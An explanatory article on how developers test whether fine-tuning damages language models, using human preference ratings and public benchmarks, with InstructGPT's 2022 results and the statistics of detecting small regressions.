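# Testing whether fine-tuning has damaged a language model: ratings on real user prompts and scores on public benchmarks

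## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the two kinds of test

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data or rewards. Developers use it to turn a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It can also make the model worse at things it could do before, such as translating or answering questions about a passage. To check for this damage, developers have people compare outputs on real user prompts, and they score the model on public benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a fixed scoring rule) before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI ran both tests in 2022 on InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, and set the pattern for later work.

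### From base model to assistant

A base model has gone through pre-training only. Its developers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters on a very large body of text so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. This objective doesn't include following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives an example in which the largest GPT-3 received a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. It responded with three more requests for stories. That is a reasonable continuation of a web page, since a page with one writing exercise may well have several.

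Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective and changes the text. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on software for this kind of training, gives the loss as

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid \text{inst}, x_{<i})$$

where *inst* is the instruction and $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the human answer. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of that answer, given the instruction and the tokens before it.

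An example answer shows one good response but not how much worse the alternatives are. Comparisons provide that information, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them to train a reward model. Developers make this model by removing the final layer from a copy of the SFT model and training the copy to output a single number for a prompt and response. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward of the response that the rater preferred, $r_l$ is the reward of the other, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first response's reward minus the second's is therefore the predicted log odds that a person will prefer the first. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of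 1 predicts 73% and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

OpenAI used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, for the last stage. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The reward model replaces human labellers at this stage.

It is an imperfect stand-in, and if developers train hard enough against it they get responses that it overrates. Hence the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) spells it out token by token: for each token, training subtracts from the reward

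$$\beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the token and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model. With $\beta = 0.05$, that paper's usual setting, a token whose probability has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 costs about 0.035. Note that the reference in InstructGPT is the SFT model and not the base model. So the penalty discourages drift from the SFT model, and whatever damage SFT itself did goes unpunished.

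Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pre-training. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pre-train GPT-3. It used 4.9 for its largest SFT model and 60 for its largest InstructGPT model, less than 2% of the GPT-3 total.

### How each test assigns a score

Many benchmark items are multiple-choice, and the model can answer these without writing anything. The tester looks up the probability the model gives each option and takes the most probable one as its answer. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Long options tend to have lower total probabilities, so the tester must decide how to account for length. Some testers average over tokens. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic study of assistants, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) scored some of their tests with $\log[P(a \mid q)/P(a)]$, which measures how much more probable the question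 $q$ makes the answer $a$. They also tried several measures on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The choice of measure hardly affected the trends but changed the absolute scores a great deal.

For other benchmarks, the model writes an answer and a program grades it. If the answer is code, the program runs tests on it. If it is a short phrase, the program can check for an exact match with a reference answer or compute F1. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "It was Marie Curie", recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match gives zero. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences can therefore lose points even if its answers are still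 correct. Translation benchmarks commonly use BLEU, which counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a human translation and lowers the score of output that is too short.

The tester also decides whether to put worked examples before each test item. Zero-shot testing uses none, and few-shot testing uses several. Base models often need the examples to identify what kind of answer the tester wants.

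In a preference test, human raters read a prompt and the outputs of two or more models, then choose the output they prefer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its output. To place many models on one scale, OpenAI compared each with a fixed baseline, its 175-billion-parameter SFT model, chosen because it performed near the middle of the group. Every model would nearly always beat a very weak baseline, so their win rates would barely differ. OpenAI's raters also scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7.

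Askell and colleagues instead had raters judge many pairings, about 6,000 comparisons in total, and fitted Elo scores to the results. In this rating system, borrowed from chess, a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate. Scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed at 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the rating process, because the crowdworkers had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly.

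Both kinds of test fit one formula:

$$S_D(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,s(x, M(x))\,\big]$$

Both kinds of test average a score $s$ over model $M$'s responses to prompts $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$. In a benchmark, $D$ usually gives every item equal weight and $s$ is a mechanical rule. In a preference test on real prompts, $D$ is the prompt distribution, meaning the mix of requests weighted by how often each kind occurs, and $s$ is a person's verdict (1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or the mark out of 7).

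Since $D$ and $s$ both differ between the two tests, the tests can give opposite results and both be correct. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score by 10 points on writing tasks and lowers it by 20 on translation, with the same scorer for both. If users ask for writing 90% of the time and translation 10% of the time, the model's average score on their prompts rises by 7 points, while its score on a translation benchmark falls by 20.

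### The tax as a subtraction

To align a model, in this literature, means roughly to make it act as people intend. The alignment tax is then the performance lost in doing so, on tasks that somebody cares about. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a difference of two scores on the same evaluation set, which in the notation above is

$$T = S_D(M_{\text{before}}) - S_D(M_{\text{after}})$$

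A positive $T$ is a loss, and a negative $T$ is a gain, which Askell and colleagues call a "bonus". Computing $T$ involves several choices, each of which can flip its sign.

The size of the tax depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to a pre-trained model, but the results they report start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training. That comparison is sensible for studying the effect of safety training, but it measures a different quantity from the one they defined. Suppose a base model scores 60, its instruction-tuned version scores 70, and a version with added safety training scores 65. The tax is 5 points when measured from the instruction-tuned model and minus 5 when measured from the base model.

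Prompt format also affects benchmark scores, sometimes more than alignment does. Askell and colleagues aligned their models lightly, by putting fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each input. This slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, but changing the format of the passages affected the score much more. Few-shot examples may also help a base model more than its fine-tuned descendant, so a zero-shot comparison can show a gain where a few-shot comparison shows a loss.

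The measured loss also depends on the scorer. A full-sentence answer like the one in the Marie Curie example scores zero under exact match and gets partial credit under F1, while a human grader who cares only about the facts would see no loss.

### How small a drop can a test detect?

A drop of two points may be real, or it may be an accident of which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible ones. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is

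$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

and the usual 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 problems. At 80% accuracy the standard error is 3.1 points, so the interval is about 6 points each way, and many reported regressions would fit inside it. With 5,000 questions the interval shrinks to about 1.1 points each way. The formula works for win rates as well, with $n$ as the number of independent comparisons.

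If you treat two scores as separate measurements, the squares of their standard errors add up. But the model before fine-tuning and the model after it have usually answered the same questions, and it would be a waste to ignore that. Take 1,000 questions, with 70% right before and 68% right after. Treated as unrelated scores, the difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 2.1, which is no evidence of anything. Now go through the answers item by item, and suppose the models differ on only 40 questions: the new model lost 30 and gained 10. The other 960 contribute no difference, and the standard error falls to about 0.6. The same 2 points now stand out clearly. In general,

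$$SE_{\text{paired}}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. Miller expects a positive correlation even between unrelated models. A fine-tuned model and its own parent presumably agree a good deal more, so a test for regressions is where pairing ought to help most.

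Miller calculates in a worked example that a benchmark needs 969 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. He recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. His arithmetic seems to contain a slip. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1/9 for the per-question differences, but his own formula gives 1/12, which would reduce the requirement to about 730 questions, still the same order of magnitude. The example also leaves out the randomness of sampled answers. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions scored by next-token probability, but sampling adds noise when models write out their answers. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of taking one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

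The assumption most likely to fail is that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading benchmark on which InstructGPT's developers looked for regressions, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula also understates the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing the same year found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

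Developers usually check more than one benchmark. With twenty independent benchmarks and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one spurious difference is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison the user runs, including any they might prefer not to report.

### Where the term comes from, and why a high tax matters

The phrase "alignment tax" was in use before it was applied to benchmark scores, and its original meaning was wider. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the spread of the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The reading list on the EA Forum's wiki is consistent with that account, as it includes a February 2017 page by Yudkowsky on added development time and a talk by Christiano. In a comment on Christiano's post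 of the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on the field, explained the tax as "extra technical cost for safety", a definition that doesn't refer to benchmarks.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* uses the term in the broad sense, which covers developer time, extra compute and lost performance relative to building an unaligned alternative. The tax can range from zero, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance. For cases in between, the entry attributes two strategies to Christiano: making developers and governments willing to accept the tax, or reducing it.

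The narrow sense of "alignment tax", lost performance on particular tasks, appears in a 2021 study by Askell and colleagues and then in the InstructGPT paper, where it refers to regressions on public benchmarks. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, later counted lost performance, development effort and delay before deployment as separate taxes. His rough guess is that InstructGPT's development cost 5 to 20% of GPT-3's, and the first run through the whole process took about nine months. Benchmark scores don't measure development effort or delay. Leike also proposes measuring lost performance in terms closer to money, as the extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to get back to the old score. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one every time, the tax is 100%.

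The InstructGPT paper and Leike both argue that, without an enforced common standard, a high alignment tax gives developers an incentive to skip alignment. If one of several companies with equally capable base models loses some of capability X by aligning its model, customers who need X have a reason to switch to a competitor's less aligned model. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he grants that the products also differed in other ways.

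The argument depends on what customers do with the model ($D$). A loss on a translation benchmark matters to someone who needs translations, but someone who wants help with an email may never notice it, and may gain far more from a model that follows instructions. Leike says that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, so on their own prompts the tax was negative. He also thinks market pressure hardly matters for AI systems that developers use for alignment research, because those systems have no competitors. In that case, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable.

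## 2022: InstructGPT rated by people on prompts from OpenAI's API

OpenAI used real users' prompts to test whether fine-tuning had made GPT-3 more useful. The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers of its API (the service through which other companies' software uses the models) could type a prompt and read the output. OpenAI used no prompts from customers' finished products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that consent was easier to get in the Playground, where an alert warned users whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model that OpenAI might train later models on their prompts. The ratings therefore reflect how the models performed when people tried them by hand, rather than in finished products, which might send one template thousands of times with different contents. Developers tested models on live conversations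 only later.

### Building the test set

The InstructGPT model on the Playground was an early version that OpenAI had trained only on example answers and deployed in January 2021, according to the company's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). GPT-3's users seldom wrote instructions, so contractors wrote the first ones needed for training. They invented some tasks freely, wrote other instructions with several worked examples attached, and based the rest on uses that customers had described when they applied for access.

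What people ask for depends on the model they are using, so a prompt distribution goes out of date. OpenAI's customers began to send instructions once they had a model that followed them. Similarly, *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of real users' queries, contains unusually long queries partly because GPT-4 Turbo, one of the chatbots used to collect them, could accept up to 128,000 tokens.

OpenAI then cleaned the collection. Where prompts shared a long opening stretch of text, it treated them as near-duplicates and thinned them out. It took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID, so that a heavy user couldn't dominate. It also split the data by user ID, which kept everyone whose prompts it used for testing out of the training data. (The paper's appendix describes the limit and the split as per organization, which would be a little stricter.)

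Splitting the prompts by user is important for a fair test. People tend to send many variations on one task, so a random split would put some of a customer's variations in the training set and the rest in the test set. The model could then do well on that customer's task without having improved on anyone else's.

The test set contained 3,196 prompts from roughly 1,770 customers, or about 1.8 per customer. Because each customer supplied so few, treating the prompts as independent is much safer than it was for DROP's questions, which share passages. Half the test prompts were 49 tokens or shorter, a few dozen words at most.

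To see what customers wanted, OpenAI had contractors sort the prompts in its reward-model dataset by use case. The examples below paraphrase prompts that researchers wrote to resemble real ones.

| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
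| Chat | 8.4% | Reply to a customer who wants to cancel |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a news article |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up a word on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Answer questions about a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

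Translation falls under rewriting, so it makes up at most 6.6% of these prompts. More than 96% of the data was in English.

### The raters and their questions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them using a screening test that measured how well they spotted sensitive material and how often they agreed with the researchers. These contractors also wrote the example answers and made the comparisons used in training, so they might have rated the model highly because it matched their own tastes. OpenAI therefore hired a second group, the held-out labellers, from the same two companies. They took no screening test and produced no training data.

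Raters gave each output a mark out of 7, answered yes/no questions about it, and then ranked the outputs for that prompt. The questions covered whether the output attempted the right task, whether it met explicit constraints such as a length limit, and whether it was appropriate for a customer assistant. Others covered sexual or violent content, harmful advice, and expressions of opinion. OpenAI also tried a general label for "potentially harmful" outputs, but dropped it because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the text.

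One of the yes/no labels was "hallucination", meaning that the output added information that wasn't in the supplied text. It applied to closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, where the output should draw only on that text. Raters can check for hallucination by reading the text, whereas checking a claim about the world may take a long time.

The conference version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that training labellers agreed with each other about which of two outputs was better 72.6% of the time (±1.5), and held-out labellers 77.3% of the time (±1.3). Chance agreement would be 50%. It is slightly odd that the held-out labellers agreed more, since they had not taken a screening test. The paper also cites an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4), so the contractors seem to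 have been about as consistent as specialists at a task where people often disagree.

### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. "InstructGPT" here means PPO-ptx, the version whose training included some pre-training text to limit losses on benchmarks. Raters liked it about as much as the version trained without that text.

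Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline on such prompts because it often continues an instruction instead of carrying it out. OpenAI therefore also tested GPT-3 with a few worked examples placed before each instruction. Two researchers each spent an hour trying out versions of this text on GPT-3, and OpenAI used the one with the highest reward-model score. Against GPT-3 with these examples, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% (±4).

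InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 is a lead of about 300 Elo points, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a better prompt is a lead of about 155. An hour or two of work on the prompt, with no training, had removed nearly half the lead, and a longer search for a good prompt might have removed more. The 71% figure is more informative about what fine-tuning added to GPT-3's abilities, while 85% is closer to what a customer who just typed an instruction would have noticed. OpenAI suggests thinking of the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts alone.

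Sampling error can't explain either result. The paper's error bars are 95% confidence intervals, and even the bottom of the lower interval, 67%, is well above 50%. By the standard-error formula for a share, intervals of this width correspond to roughly 500 independent comparisons each.

From worst to best, raters ranked GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples, the SFT model, and the models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the InstructGPT paper reports that this held even when GPT-3 had worked examples. OpenAI concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment for its customers' tasks than training larger ones. The ratings don't show that the small model knew as much as the large one, because more than half of the requests were for writing or ideas, where a model probably gains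 more from doing what the user asked than from knowing more facts.

On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT hallucinated 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. These rates come from fewer prompts than the win rates, because only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain. OpenAI pooled its three model sizes for the yes/no labels because it had too little data to separate them in its main results, so both rates are averages over models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT also attempted the right task and followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. Sexual content, violent content and some other problems were too rare to show a difference.

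### Did the test favour InstructGPT?

The prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT model, who had written them to suit it. Because this could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, OpenAI repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of those were the beginning of a text for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off at the third. The results didn't change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. This is good evidence that InstructGPT's lead didn't depend on instruction-style prompts, since a base model should do best when it only has to continue a text.

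The held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers. OpenAI also tested whether its reward models could predict the choices of new labellers. It divided the training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% (±0.9), against 72.4% (±0.4) for labellers whose choices had been in the training data. So a little of what a reward model learns is specific to its labellers, but most of it applies to other labellers too. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, which suggests that the reward models could predict a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller could.

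All these people were recruited through the same two companies, though, and followed OpenAI's instructions. Most of the training labellers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The agreement among all these people shows that the preferences weren't peculiar to 40 individuals, but others, such as a French novelist or a hospital administrator, might choose differently.

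### Instruction training on public datasets

A cheaper way to teach a model to follow instructions was to take existing public datasets for language tasks, put an instruction in front of each item, and train on the result. FLAN and T0 are two such collections. OpenAI fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and chose the checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) that its reward model scored highest.

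The FLAN and T0 models both beat plain GPT-3 and did about as well as GPT-3 with worked examples. In direct comparisons, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (both ±4 points). The table gives each model's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, the usual baseline.

| Model (175 billion parameters) | Win rate against the SFT model |
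|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 26.8% |

The InstructGPT paper's introduction describes the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the baseline. This understates the gap, as raters chose the baseline in seven out of ten comparisons.

InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning and the FLAN and T0 models were not, so its higher ratings reflect both the method and the data. The SFT baseline is a cleaner comparison because, like FLAN and T0, it learned by imitating answers. People rated it above those models too. It was trained on about 13,000 prompts, repeated many times, while they were trained on a million examples, so the kind of data evidently mattered far more than the amount.

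OpenAI offers two explanations. First, creators of public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification, question answering and, to some extent, summarization and translation. But classification and question answering made up only about 18% of its customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make a public dataset as varied as real users' prompts, at least in the kinds of input those users care about.

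Style may also have contributed, because answers in public datasets are often a single word or a short phrase, whereas OpenAI's contractors wrote theirs for a person to read. A rater might therefore prefer the SFT model's answer even when the FLAN model's is equally correct. Overall win rates can't separate the effects of task mix, variety and style. Comparing the models on each use case would test the task-mix explanation directly. If that explanation is right, the FLAN and T0 models should do much better on classification and question answering than on stories.

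### How the task mix can reverse a verdict

Suppose that raters compare a new version of a model with the old one. (All the win rates in this example are invented.) The new version wins 65% of comparisons on generation and brainstorming, only 20% on classification and question answering, and 50% on everything else. Write $g$ for the share of prompts that ask for generation or brainstorming and $q$ for the share that ask for classification or question answering. The overall win rate is

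$$W = 0.65\,g + 0.20\,q + 0.50\,(1 - g - q) = 0.50 + 0.15\,g - 0.30\,q$$

so the new version comes out ahead only if $g$ is more than twice $q$.

| Prompt mix | $g$ | $q$ | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shares from 2022 | 57% | 18% | 53.2% |
| Somewhat more questions | 45% | 30% | 47.8% |
| Mostly questions, like many benchmark collections | 10% | 80% | 27.5% |

The models, the raters and the win rate on each task are the same in every row. Moving 12% of the prompts from writing to questions is enough to turn an improvement into a regression. A developer who looked only at the 53.2% would see a small gain and miss that the new version loses four out of five comparisons on questions. A separate win rate for each kind of task would show this loss.

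Later studies support the premise that benchmark tasks differ from what users ask for. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) examined 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4 to label what each user wanted. The researchers found a conspicuous gap between these queries and established benchmarks, as users leaned towards matters of daily life. However, people chose which conversations to share, so ShareGPT is not a random sample of chatbot use.

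Taking test prompts from real users doesn't determine how much each kind of task should count, either. The benchmarks *WildBench* and ArenaHard both draw on real users' queries, but ArenaHard concentrates on coding and debugging, while *WildBench* aims to match the range of tasks that users bring. If fine-tuning made a model better at coding but worse at everything else, its score could rise on ArenaHard and fall on *WildBench*.

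*ChatBench* (2025) also describes a large shift between benchmark questions and real users' questions, and its experiment removes that shift by having people work through benchmark questions with a model. It compares their results with those of the model alone and of people alone. The dataset covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations with two models. Because the questions stay the same, any difference between the model alone and the person with the model has to come from the interaction. OpenAI's 2022 test didn't examine interaction, because its raters judged finished outputs and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

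### Whose judgment the win rate records

Because the raters hadn't written the prompts, they had to infer what the users wanted. They marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of test prompts, and OpenAI asked them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts is reasonable, but it removes requests on which a model has to guess well or ask for clarification. Even when a request is clear, raters may not know what matters to the user. They can tell whether a formal letter has been made more light-hearted, for example, but only the user knows whether the recipient will be amused.

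The customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people to the API from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that this biased the group towards OpenAI's own networks. The 57% and 18% are shares of the prompts these early customers typed into the Playground, so a bank or a school would need to measure the shares among its own users' prompts.

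Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money. That is sensible for estimating an average over many prompts, because rating a new prompt usually adds more information than getting a second opinion on an old one. But it leaves the meaning of 85% uncertain. Everyone might prefer InstructGPT on 85% of the prompts and GPT-3 on the other 15%. In that case, some requests now get a worse answer, and the developer ought to find out what they have in common. Or people might split 85 to 15 on every prompt, in which case no group of requests gets worse answers and a minority of people simply has different tastes. A second rater would help to tell these cases apart, because two raters would always agree in the first case and would agree about 75% of the time in the second. The published agreement rates aren't specific to this pair of models, so they don't answer the question.

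OpenAI also changed its instructions to labellers between training and testing. While collecting training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was "what we really care about". The change probably made no difference on most prompts, but it would matter for a question OpenAI gave both models about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT gave tips, and GPT-3 just produced more questions like it. A rater who puts helpfulness first would choose the tips, but one who puts harmlessness first might well choose GPT-3's useless reply.

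The change therefore probably reduced InstructGPT's wins and is unlikely to have inflated the 85%. Under the final instructions, raters could still choose an output that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. Raters decided for themselves what counted as "much more helpful". Rewriting such instructions can change the win rate even when the outputs are the same, so a developer checking for a regression between two versions of a model has to have both rated under the same rules.

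## 2022: InstructGPT on public benchmarks, and the repair by pre-training data

The same training looked less successful on public benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's first models did worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage and at translating French. To remedy this, OpenAI kept training the model on ordinary web text during reinforcement learning, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes. This added text distinguishes PPO-ptx, the version OpenAI calls InstructGPT, from PPO.

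### What the benchmark items look like

OpenAI singles out four benchmarks on which PPO did worse than GPT-3: SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag, and a French–English set from the 2015 WMT, a yearly machine translation competition.

SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, including whether a model can tell that a passage doesn't contain the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) created it by adding more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to an existing dataset. Crowdworkers wrote these to look like the answerable ones, and a strong system scored 86% F1 on the old dataset but only 66% on the new one. OpenAI prompted the model to reply "Not in background" if the passage lacked the information. For example, suppose a passage says only that a bridge opened in 1932 and carried trams until 1958. The answer to "When did the bridge open?" is "1932", and the answer to "Who designed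 the bridge?" is "Not in background".

DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic as well as reading. One passage gives a city's population by age: 12.0% under 18, 55.2% from 18 to 24, 15.3% from 25 to 44, and smaller shares in the older groups. The question is which age group was second largest, and the answer is "25 to 44". In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that the best systems at the time reached 32.7% F1, compared with 96.4% for human experts.

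A HellaSwag item consists of the beginning of a description and four possible endings, and the model has to pick the most sensible ending. In one item, people are water-skiing behind a boat and doing jumps. The endings include someone surfing on the boat's waves and two of the skiers falling onto rock. The WMT items are sentences to translate, such as "Je suis payé de manière décente, mais pas de manière extravagante" (I'm paid decently, but not extravagantly).

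OpenAI also reported scores on the language benchmarks QuAC, RTE, SST and WSC. In QuAC, the model answers the latest question in a conversation about a passage. In RTE, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a passage. In SST, it labels a snippet of text, such as a line from a film review, as positive or negative. In WSC, it works out which noun a pronoun refers to. For example, in "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry", "she" is Joan.

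For HellaSwag, RTE and SST, OpenAI compared the probabilities of the answer options, averaged over tokens. For the other five benchmarks, the model generated an answer. OpenAI always took the most probable next token and cut the output off at the first line break. Under this rule, a model that tended to start with a line break, or to explain before answering, would lose points even on questions it could answer correctly.

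### Scores of the largest models

These scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with accuracies given as percentages. Few-shot prompts contained four additional passages with their questions for SQuADv2 and DROP, two for QuAC, and fifteen worked examples for each of the other benchmarks.

| Few-shot | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
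| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| French–English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST (accuracy) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| WSC (accuracy) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |

| Zero-shot | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
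| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| QuAC (F1) | 42.55 | 45.22 | 34.52 | 41.60 |
| French–English (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| SST (accuracy) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| WSC (accuracy) | 74.0 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 |

(OpenAI also published scores on two summarization benchmarks. The two rows are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

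PPO's biggest few-shot loss is on SQuADv2, nearly 18 points, followed by WSC and translation. But scores rose on RTE, where PPO gained 14 points without examples and 10 with them, and PPO-ptx gained 15 with them. GPT-3 had plenty of room to improve there, since its zero-shot score of 56.3% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. I suspect the gains came because a model trained to do what a prompt asks is better at treating a yes/no question as a question. SFT also improved on QuAC, both with and without examples.

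### Six questions out of 104

Some of these differences are too small to distinguish from noise. WSC has only 104 items. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 77 right and PPO got 71, a drop of 5.7 points from 74.0% to 68.3%. The standard error of each score is about 4.4 points. If the scores are treated as separate measurements, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, which is larger than the drop.

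Both models answered the same 104 questions, so a paired comparison could detect a smaller difference, but only if nearly all the changes went in one direction. If PPO lost six questions and gained none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it lost seven and gained one, the figure would be 7%. OpenAI released the models' outputs on the benchmarks where they write answers, so anyone could count the questions lost and gained.

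With examples, the WSC drop is larger, from 83 right answers to 68. That is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be significant if it were the only comparison. But PPO has sixteen scores in the two tables. If none of them had really changed and they were independent, the chance of at least one gap that large would still be about one in four.

The RTE gains are less likely to be noise. RTE has 277 items, and PPO's zero-shot gain of 14 points is about 3.5 standard errors. HellaSwag has 10,042 items, so even its 3-point differences are well beyond sampling noise. The large losses on SQuADv2, which has 11,873 items, are too.

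### How much of the loss PPO-ptx recovers

The share of PPO's loss that PPO-ptx wins back is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{PPO-ptx}} - S_{\text{PPO}}}{S_{\text{GPT-3}} - S_{\text{PPO}}}$$

where $S$ is a model's score. On few-shot SQuADv2, PPO lost 17.80 points and PPO-ptx scored 17.98 points higher than PPO, so $R$ is 101%.

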